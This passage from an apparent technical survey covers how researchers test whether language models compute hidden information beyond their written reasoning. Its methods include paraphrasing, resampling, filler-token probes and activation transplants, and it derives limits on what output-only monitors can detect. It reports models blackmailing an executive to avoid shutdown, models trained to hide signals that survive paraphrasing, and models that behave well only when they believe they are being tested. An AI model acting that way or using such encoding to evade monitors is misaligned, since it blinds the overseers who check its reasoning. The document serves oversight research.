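These results make it unsafe to assume that large models leave stored values unused. The main experiments covered single operations in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the larger ones compressed to about four bits per weight. Of five other models considered for the code experiments, only Mistral 7B did the task well enough to include. Where models store information may also change with their size. *SCIT* found that small models that reason in hidden states kept arithmetic results at the last hidden steps, whereas capable 8-billion-parameter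 models relied on the prompt's cache or the whole cache.

### Which figure to report

To describe a model's present behaviour, an evaluator should report the untrained model's result, which on the code task is 15.2% accuracy, or at least 0.07 bits. The evaluator should also report the routing result, because a model that rarely takes a value from the cache may still depend on the cache to find that value in the text.

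The trained readers' 61–69%, or at least 1.5 to 1.9 bits, is the relevant figure for what further training could expose. The evaluator should state the adapter's size and what it was trained on, since another reader could extract more from the same cache. Neither figure measures what a monitor would miss, because every value was also written in the description lines.

Developers keep training their models, and ordinary training also improves how a model reads its own states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) took hidden states from Pythia-1B, a small open model, at step 256 of pretraining and decoded them with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000. The later matrix predicted the next token better than the matrix from step 256, by 1.5 nats per token.

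## Paraphrasing and resampling the text

Probes, transplants and trained readers require access to a model's hidden states. A researcher without that access can still edit the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, if the developer lets users replace the model's text with an edited version.

Researchers can reword a model's written reasoning to test whether its exact wording carries information beyond its meaning, but this doesn't test whether hidden states carry information. A model that computed its answers entirely in its hidden states, without using the written reasoning, would give the same answers after rewording. To detect computation in the hidden states, researchers have to remove the meaning of the text and keep its length, as in the filler tests.

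### Why the text has to change

Giving a model the same question and its own reasoning in a new session can't show whether the text alone is enough to produce the answer. The text determines the cache, apart from rounding, so the model rebuilds the hidden states it had before. Suppose it wrote "Mozart died at 35, and 35 + 93 = 128" and then answered 128. In the new session, it will answer 128 with the same probability, whether it relies on the written sum or on something it worked out internally.

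Removing part of the prompt makes the test informative because the rebuilt hidden states can then contain information about the missing part only if the written reasoning reveals it. If the answer stays the same, and the model couldn't have guessed it from the rest of the prompt, the reasoning's tokens must contain the information needed for that answer.

Another option is to give the text to a different model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure how much a piece of reasoning helps the model that wrote it and how much it helps a trusted model. (Steganography means hiding information in ordinary-looking text.) Both models have to answer immediately, and the steganographic gap is

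(writer's accuracy with the reasoning − without it) − (trusted model's accuracy with the reasoning − without it).

This is a version of usable information measured in accuracy instead of bits. In one experiment, two models, a writer and a trusted model, had to track a coin through a series of flips. Both had learned to reason in code words, but the trusted model knew only some of the writer's. The writer's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the trusted model's by 37, a gap of 15 points, or 29% of the writer's gain.

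Differences in ability can distort the gap. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more from readable reasoning than the 14-billion-parameter model that had written it, because the smaller model did worse without the reasoning. A positive gap could likewise mean only that the trusted model is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several trusted models.

### Truncation and inserted mistakes

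Lanham and colleagues, whose 2023 tests found no benefit from filler, also tested whether their 175-billion-parameter model used its written reasoning. The model typically wrote about four sentences before answering a multiple-choice question.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, prompted the model to answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full reasoning. If the answer often changes, the later sentences matter. If it rarely changes, the model could have answered without them, but the test doesn't show whether the model used the earlier sentences or only the question.

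To insert a mistake, they had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning and answered. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. A changed answer like this shows that the model used the written step, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it.

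The table gives results for four of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the points where Lanham and colleagues cut or edited the text.

| Benchmark | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
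| Text completion (HellaSwag) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting from it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that larger models rely less on the text because they can answer confidently without it. Their model wrote only a few sentences, so these figures don't apply directly to current reasoning models, which often write thousands of words about much harder problems.

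### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Truncation can miss the importance of a sentence that affects the answer by shaping what the model writes next. A plan such as "convert the number to decimal first" doesn't contain the answer, so a model that has to answer right after writing it may do no better than it would have without the plan.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning:

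1. They chose a sentence, deleted it and everything after it, and had the model write 100 new continuations from that point.
2. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning, as judged by a model that compares sentences.
3. They generated another 100 continuations from the text with the original sentence in place.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

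The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance = Σₐ p(a | different sentence) log₂ [ p(a | different sentence) / p(a | original sentence) ].

Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations with the original sentence and in 40% with a different one. In the rest, it answers 20. The importance is 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.1) = 1.08 bits. The importance would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

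Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The importance of this sentence did not show up when the model was forced to answer immediately.

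Across all 20 solutions, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps influenced the answer most. Calculations had seemed to matter most when measured with forced answers.

Both sets of continuations start from the same earlier text, and therefore from the same hidden states. A large difference in the answers must come from the sentence the model sampled, so it is evidence that the later reasoning depends on the written words. A small difference is harder to interpret because the earlier text or something in the hidden states may already have settled the answer, and resampling can't show which. The model may also restate the deleted idea a few sentences later.

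### Ideas that return and edits that don't fit

In *Thought Branches*, when an idea came back after resampling, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled again until it stayed out of the text. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience, and measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI office assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. From each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, and they generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more.

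The self-preservation sentences therefore did little to cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that self-preservation played no part, since a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes. Even when resampling shows that a stated reason had little effect, the same reason may have influenced the model through its hidden states.

They also compared handwritten sentences with ones the model had produced. Both kinds were meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains of thought had almost no effect on how often the models did these things. Sentences that the model had sampled at that point in the text had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the text right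 after them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

This is a problem for the inserted-mistake test, which also uses sentences the model didn't write. A model may ignore an inserted sentence even though it would have followed one of its own, so the test can underestimate how much the model relies on its text.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also ran a removed-prompt test. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

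Macar and colleagues then added this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, first one sentence, then two, and so on. They sampled 100 continuations at each step. The hinted answer became more common as they added sentences, usually without a sudden jump. Some of this rise was inevitable, because they had chosen texts that ended in the hinted answer. No hidden state in these runs could contain the hint, so the written words must have carried its influence, even though none of them mentioned it. The hint also changed how the model reasoned. For instance, the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often.

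A researcher could also measure the hint's effect beyond the written reasoning by adding the same partial reasoning to prompts with and without the hint. Suppose the model then gives the hinted answer 70% of the time with the hint and 50% without. The reasoning tokens are the same in both runs, so the 20-point difference must come from elsewhere. The model may be attending to the hint in the prompt or using hidden states that the hint changed, and only transplanting hidden states or blocking attention could distinguish the two.

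### Paraphrasing

To test whether wording mattered, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the first part of the reasoning. This model didn't see the question, so it couldn't add anything that would help answer it. The original model then finished the reasoning and answered. They reworded only the first part because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which any paraphrase would preserve.

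Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same on almost all the benchmarks, so the exact wording probably contributed little. If accuracy had fallen, the cause could have been that paraphrasing removed information carried by the wording, but the paraphraser could also have left out an ordinary step or used a style that confused the model.

### Comparing four conditions

To see what paraphrasing can establish when combined with other conditions, suppose three models each answer the same 1,000 questions. To remove the meaning, the researcher replaces the reasoning with dots that take up the same number of tokens.

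| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Paraphrased reasoning | 79% | 79% | 60% |
| Meaning removed, length kept | 45% | 78% | 45% |
| No reasoning | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Paraphrasing lowers model A's score by one percentage point. If the paraphraser changed the wording thoroughly, the wording contributes little, but with only 1,000 questions the true difference could be as large as about four points. Dots add five points to the score without reasoning, which suggests that the model does some useful hidden computation at their positions. The other 34 points, from 45% to 79%, require the meaning of the text.

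Models A and B score the same with paraphrased reasoning, so paraphrasing alone can't distinguish them. But B gets nearly the whole benefit of reasoning even when dots replace the written reasoning. It could produce almost all its correct answers without writing anything meaningful, so its written reasoning may reveal little about how it reaches them. Model C loses 20 points when its reasoning is reworded, but the researcher would have to check the paraphrases for missing content before attributing the loss to the wording.

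The five points that dots add for model A don't measure how much it relies on hidden states when it reasons normally. Real words have hidden states too, and replacing them with dots removes those states along with the meaning. Model A could do a lot of hidden computation alongside its written steps, and none of the four conditions would reveal it.

The dots also have to match the length of the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) replaces the entire chain of thought with a single "..." because earlier work found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. It counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the model needs its reasoning, but it removes the positions as well as the meaning, so it can't show what the model computes at those positions.

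### How many bits survive a paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information a paraphrase leaves in a text. They wrote programs that used language models to hide a random message of n bits in an answer. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. If f is the share of messages it recovered perfectly, their estimate of the surviving information is

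n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f)].

This is Fano's inequality again, with 2ⁿ equally likely values and an error rate of 1 − f. For example, if the decoder recovers a 30-bit message in 5% of answers, the estimate is 1.2 bits. The formula doesn't count partly recovered messages, so the estimate can be too low, but two other methods gave similar results.

Across about 250 general instructions and 250 mathematics questions, paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. The entropy of a model's answers is a rough ceiling on how much information its choice of words could carry. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this entropy averaged 783 bits per answer on the same instructions and 521 bits on the same mathematics questions.

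However, paraphrasing reduced the quality of the non-mathematical answers by 8%, though it barely affected the mathematical ones. The low figures apply only to the methods that Roger and Greenblatt built. A future model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning might find better methods and hide more. A paraphraser weaker than the writer may also have to keep some of the writer's choices, such as which example illustrates an idea, because it can't find a good replacement.

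### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it works might seem the most direct test, but in an exploratory attempt the rewritten text seemed to distract the model. Its performance could therefore fall even if the original wording carried nothing extra. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, avoided this problem by training models on the paraphrases:

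1. Collect 10,000 chains of thought that led to correct answers on mathematics problems, written by an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.
3. Fine-tune one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

The two copies had nearly the same accuracy, but the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse if the original wording had carried useful information. Roger also trained some models to write no reasoning and others to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both groups did poorly, so the models needed the content of the reasoning and not only the extra positions.

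Anthropic used the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks, includes a section on ruling out encoded content in its reasoning, as does at least one other Anthropic system card. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on paraphrased reasoning didn't reduce performance, and that Anthropic took this as evidence against hidden messages.

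The gap between the two copies can set an upper limit on how much the wording contributes only if one knows how much of the hidden information the paraphraser removes. For example, if it removes at least a fifth, and the benefit falls in proportion, the wording contributes at most five times the gap. If it removes none, the gap sets no limit, even when it is zero.

### What paraphrasing leaves behind

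Anwar and colleagues objected that the test assumes paraphrasing removes any encoding, and showed that this assumption can be false. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to summarise loan applications and signal the applicant's nationality in one of six ways without mentioning it. Two used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used the meaning of the summary. The same model then decided on the loan from the summary. The correct decision depended on nationality, so a reader who missed the signal could be right only about 70% of the time.

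They tried a mild paraphraser, adapted from Roger's instructions, and an aggressive one told to disrupt every possible signal. The table shows how often the model then made the correct decision.

| Where the signal was | No paraphrase | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording or grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

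The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted formatting and wording, but it also damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries. For example, it turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure. Neither could do much to remove signals carried by the meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

Both possible results of the training test are therefore ambiguous. If the two copies perform equally well, the original texts may have contained no hidden information, the paraphrases may still contain it, or the base model may have failed to learn the code from the originals. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden information or damaged ordinary reasoning.

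Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 may still be right despite this objection. Anwar and colleagues planted simple signals through training, and loan summaries can vary more in content than mathematical reasoning can. Signals that a model developed on its own might be less distinct and easier to remove. If the paraphraser demonstrably changes superficial details of wording, a null result is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't depend on them, but much weaker evidence that the text contains nothing a monitor would miss.

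Anwar and colleagues prefer to compare two readers, the trained model and a trusted one. On the original summaries, the trained model was 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate for all six signals, including those that survived both paraphrasers. But the evaluator has to know which decision the hidden information might affect and get the best performance out of the trusted model. For one of the formatting signals, the trusted model's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote the summary in its own style, so about a third of the 52-point gap had come from its unfamiliarity with the original style.

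## A worked measurement: arithmetic done over rows of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues applied three of these methods to the same kinds of questions. They compared accuracy with and without filler, read the hidden states at the filler positions, and transplanted those states between runs. They tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that has a trillion parameters.

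### Accuracy with and without filler

Each prompt contained five worked examples, then a question, a row of filler and the word "Answer:". The table shows accuracy without filler and with a length of filler that improved it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
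| A letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

The systems of equations require no recall. In the example, the model has to start from 51 and compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, while ignoring equations in the prompt that don't affect the answer.

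Counting filler changed more of DeepSeek V3's answers to two-fact questions than its small net gain shows. It turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, and the significance level that Brauer and colleagues report implies that around 80 went from right to wrong.

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the one-fact questions. Scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, though it stayed above the baseline. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the number of positions, and some sequences seem to hinder the model. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected if the model uses the dots to work on the question.

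This control isn't conclusive, though. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.5. On four-digit multiplication, filler after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, while filler before it gave 73.4%. But when they tested Qwen3-235B without worked examples, counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text. Those positions couldn't contain anything about the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Researchers have to examine the hidden states at the dots to find out whether a model works on the question there.

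### Where the addends and the sum appear

In DeepSeek V3, adding filler reduced the share of the answer position's attention that went to the question at layer 40 from 15.8% to 3–4%. With 100 dots, 18% went to the filler. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the filler positions' attention went to the question. This pattern is consistent with information passing from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

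To see what the dots contained, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They considered only number tokens and counted how often the highest-ranked one matched the true value. On two-fact questions with ten dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read near the start of the filler and the second was easiest to read later. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer.

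The first addend was easiest to read at the label "Filler:" in front of the dots, where the top number at layer 50 was correct for 78.7% of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly. The second addend reached 57.8% at one of the dots, and the sum reached 88.5% at the answer position in layer 59. By that layer the model has nearly finished computing its next token, so the sum there is mostly the answer it is about to write. The addends are better evidence of information passing between positions, because the model never writes them.

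When the model answered wrongly, the addends were still readable but the sum was almost absent. Across the filler as a whole, the sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. This is unsurprising, since a model that had formed the right sum would usually have given the right answer. The addends are more informative, because they show that the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them. Both addends were among the top two numbers for 55% of wrong answers and 34% of correct ones, probably because the sum no longer took one of the places when the answer was wrong.

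For questions about capital cities, by contrast, the city's name was readable in 58% of cases when DeepSeek V3 got the letter right and 48% when it got it wrong, so some of those errors were probably failures of recall.

Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on 500 systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values were spread across the dots but appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more room for its usual single-pass computation rather than a way to reason step by step. This fits the limit on serial depth, although the comparison is only visual and covers one task.

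### Decoding values without knowing them in advance

All these readings require knowing which number to look for, and an overseer usually doesn't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a four-stage procedure that needs no labels and no training:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. This removes tokens that are always prominent, such as formatting.
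3. Add up each token's scores over all these layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One list for a two-fact question included the Chinese character for boron and its atomic number, 5, as well as "Neptune", "Np" and 93, the atomic number of neptunium. It also included "Californ", and californium's atomic number is 98, the sum of 5 and 93.

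Brauer and colleagues counted a success if the right value was among the top two candidates. For two-fact questions, both addends had to be in the top two. The table covers questions that the models answered correctly, with either no judge or one of two Claude models judging.

| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
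| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

For the equations, the target was the middle value in the chain, 81 in the example. When the target wasn't the top number, the next value in the chain usually was.

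A judge can raise the score by interpreting the list or by guessing. To test for guessing, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different question, and accuracy fell to about 1%. They then kept only the numbers in the two-fact lists. Sonnet's score for DeepSeek V3 dropped from 82% to 36%, almost the same as with no judge, so Sonnet's advantage came from words such as the names of elements. On the equations, where the variable names are meaningless, the judge added almost nothing.

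In another control, Brauer and colleagues kept the words in the list but replaced the two addends with random numbers. Sonnet still named both addends in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. The right numbers weren't in the list in these cases, so Sonnet must have worked them out, most likely from the element names. This conflicts with Brauer and colleagues' conclusion that the judge only selects from candidates in the list. The information still came from the hidden states, but the judge's success doesn't prove that the model had represented the number itself. The scores without a judge are safer evidence of that.

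The procedure uses no labels, but it does get other help. The judge's instructions mentioned a calculation and asked for two specific numbers. Subtracting the average requires many prompts with the same layout, which an overseer examining a single unusual response wouldn't have. This step raised Sonnet's score from 74% to 82% with ten dots, but it can hurt with counting filler, where it removes numbers the judge needs.

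Most of the internal analyses used models compressed to about four bits per weight. With ten dots, Sonnet scored 87% on a more precise version of DeepSeek V3 and 82% on the compressed one, so compression doesn't explain the result.

### Transplanting the dots

To check that DeepSeek V3 uses the values the lens can read, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the attention keys and values at the filler positions between paired prompts. For one-fact questions, they used 500 pairs with the same number to add but different facts, such as Mozart plus 93 and Schubert plus 93. For the equations, the pairs had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. For two-fact questions, the pairs differed in only one element, so only one addend changed.

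| What differed between the runs | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer, before → after | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact (100 dots) | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| The middle value of the equations (100 dots) | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| The first addend (50 dots) | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| The second addend (50 dots) | 436 | 90 → 32 | 2.8% |

They then tested whether the positions where the lens had found an addend were the ones that affected the answer. Of the 53 filler positions in the two-fact prompts, they picked 12 where the lens's top number matched the first addend in more than 15% of correctly answered questions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up 65 places, which is 93% of the 70 places it moved when they transplanted the whole filler. Transplanting the other 41 moved it only 12 places and never switched the model's answer. For the second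 addend, 16 positions produced 85% of the shift.

The 41 remaining positions are a demanding control, because if a transplant worked just by disturbing the model, changing 41 positions should have had at least as much effect as changing 12. The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects of separate transplants aren't additive. Brauer and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 20% and 30%, which selected fewer positions and gave weaker results, so the 93% is the most favourable of three figures.

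### Why ranks and answers give different impressions

The effect of the same 500 transplants looks like a near-complete takeover when measured by the move from 96th to 11th place, but looks weak when measured by the 13% swap rate.

Suppose the model gives 128 a probability of 70% in the Mozart run and gives 124, the Schubert answer, only 0.01%, which puts it in 96th place. A transplant that makes 124 fifty times as likely raises it to 0.5%. That could move it up to 11th place, because dozens of unlikely tokens have similar probabilities. But 124 would have to become about 7,000 times as likely to overtake 128, if nothing else changed. Rank therefore overstates changes where many tokens have similar probabilities, and the swap rate leaves out every change that doesn't bring the answer to first place.

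Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against relying on either kind of measure to find which parts of a model contribute. They prefer the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which can show partial effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise argues that a measure based on this difference reflects a transplant's success better than the share of answers that switch. Brauer and colleagues report only ranks and swap rates, so readers can't calculate the recovery fraction used in other transplant studies.

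The choice of measure also affects the 93% figure. Transplanting all 53 positions switched the answer to the donor's in 7.4% of pairs, and transplanting only the 12 selected positions did so in 4.4%. By this measure, the 12 positions account for about 59% of the effect. For the second addend, the share falls from 85% to about 39%. These shares are imprecise because so few answers switched, but the conclusion that a few positions carry nearly all of the effect depends on measuring it by rank.

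The rank shift is good evidence that the states at the dots contain information specific to the donor's question, and that this information affects the model's output. It doesn't show that the dots determine the answer. The swap rate measures how often the donor's information overrides the recipient's own question, which is still in the cache. DeepSeek V3 can answer many of the one-fact questions without filler, so it often has another way to reach its original answer. When the donor run was right and the recipient run was wrong, the swap rate rose to 22%.

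Swaps are therefore too strict a test of whether the model uses the dots at all. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. In the other pairs where the answer changed, the model gave a third answer, so the transplant usually disrupted the calculation without replacing it. Swaps happened in only a minority of pairs, although Brauer and colleagues describe transplants that "causally swap outputs between examples" in the abstract of the conference version.

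### What the study leaves unmeasured

The study doesn't measure how many bits the filler positions carry. Ranks and swap rates don't convert into bits, and the lens readings convert only under strong assumptions. If 90 elements were equally likely, reading the first addend correctly 78.7% of the time would imply at least 4.4 of a possible 6.5 bits, by Fano's inequality. But this accuracy is for the best of hundreds of combinations of layer and position, measured only on the 244 questions out of 1,000 that the model answered correctly. Some elements are probably more common among those questions, so the 4.4-bit figure is only a rough guide.

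Brauer and colleagues also did not compare their decoder with a reader that has the prompt. Their readings concern quantity (a) and their transplants quantity (c). They did not measure quantity (b), the usable information beyond the full text, which would probably be small for questions this easy.

The logit lens reads hidden states only along directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens, so it can miss computation in other directions or in the attention patterns. As a check, Brauer and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state affects the tokens a model will produce now or later, averaged over many texts. They found the same best layers and positions for both addends and the sum, with accuracies within about two percentage points of the logit lens results. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian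 lens, notes that it too covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that most of a model's internal features lie outside the directions it reads.

Every target in the study was a number or a name, so the results don't establish whether the procedure could detect a goal or an intention to deceive. Either may leave related words in the hidden states. In a model trained to write malicious code, for example, the Jacobian lens found "secretly" and "trick". Brauer and colleagues suggest that a judge could infer a goal from such words, but they didn't test this or try the procedure on a model that had learned to disguise its hidden computation.

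It is also unclear how far the results apply to models trained to reason at length. Brauer and colleagues tested one, Kimi K2.5, after inserting an empty block where its reasoning would normally go. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When no judge was used, both addends were among the top two numbers in 80.6% of the correctly answered two-fact questions.

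Kimi K2.5 could also write the filler itself. In the 71% of attempts where it followed the required format, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25. Excluding the other attempts may have affected these figures, if the model followed the format more often on easier questions. The researchers suppressed the model's normal reasoning in all these tests, so the results don't show what it computes in its hidden states while writing a long chain of thought.

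## What the measurements mean for monitors that read only outputs

Brauer and colleagues could read a calculation in progress from the hidden states at a row of dots, where a monitor reading the text would have seen only dots. The monitor would not necessarily have missed anything important. Judging a monitor requires specifying the property it should detect, such as a coding agent cheating on its tests, and then measuring how much the text differs between runs with and without that property.

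### The limit on detection

Call the runs with the property bad and the others good. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad runs that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. Let B(t) and G(t) be the probabilities of a text t in bad and good runs, and let m(t) be the probability that the monitor flags it. Then

TPR − FPR = Σ_t m(t) [B(t) − G(t)].

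Since m(t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the monitor flags every text that is more common in bad runs and no others. This largest value is the total variation distance d between the two distributions of texts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text occurs in both. Therefore

TPR ≤ FPR + d.

If d is 0.6 and the monitor is allowed to flag no more than 1% of good runs, it can catch at most 61% of bad ones, however capable it is.

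The true maximum can be lower still. Suppose there are only three kinds of text:

| Text | Share of bad runs | Share of good runs |
|---|---|---|
| States a plan to cheat | 50% | 0% |
| Contains an odd detail | 20% | 10% |
| Looks ordinary | 30% | 90% |

Here d is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A monitor that flags the first two kinds of text catches 70% of bad runs with 10% false alarms. The difference is 0.6, so the monitor reaches the limit. To keep false alarms to 1%, it can still flag every text of the first kind but only a tenth of the texts with an odd detail, and it then catches 52% of bad runs.

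Researchers can't measure d directly for long texts, because almost every text is unique. Any monitor's true positive rate minus its false positive rate on test runs gives a lower bound on d, allowing for sampling error. An upper bound is much harder to get, so if one monitor fails, the evidence may still be in the text for a better monitor to find.

### Why hidden information need not blind a monitor

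A model can pass thousands of bits through its hidden states without lowering d, as long as it also writes down the part the monitor needs, such as "35 + 93 = 128".

A monitor can also follow text that leaves out steps, if it can fill them in. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The model's written reasoning is then an incomplete record of its computation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

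A single hidden bit can be enough to defeat a monitor that reads only outputs. If a model behaves well only when it classifies its situation as a test, the monitor needs that yes-or-no classification, but the model may never write it down. The total number of bits in the hidden states is therefore a poor measure of risk.

If a monitor has the full prompt and all the runs come from one known model, two runs with different hidden states must differ somewhere in their text (apart from rounding). The distance d is therefore 1 for any property that depends only on those states, so the monitor could in principle work out the property in every case and is limited only by computation. d drops below 1 only if the monitor sees just part of the text, doesn't know which model wrote it, or has to predict something the model has yet to sample.

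For a real monitor, the useful measure is quantity (b), the usable information that hidden states add to the full text, expressed in detection rates instead of bits. Suppose that, at a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor that reads the full text catches 61% of bad runs, and a monitor of the same kind that also reads the hidden states catches 85%. Reading only the text then lowers the detection rate by 24 percentage points.

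### Information gap and elicitation error

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which first appeared in February 2026, separates the reasons why a monitor that reads reasoning can fail. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the model's final output, and Y the property of interest, which depends only on the prompt and the output. The paper compares an ideal monitor that predicts Y from the prompt and the reasoning with one that has only the prompt. The gain in accuracy δ satisfies

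0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with the information in nats. If the reasoning contains 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) about the property, it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property, the limit has no force above 0.125 nats (0.18 bits), because the monitor with only the prompt is already right at least half the time. The result is most useful at zero, since reasoning with no information about the property can't help any monitor.

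Information in the reasoning is necessary for a gain but doesn't guarantee one. The paper splits what the reasoning reveals about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

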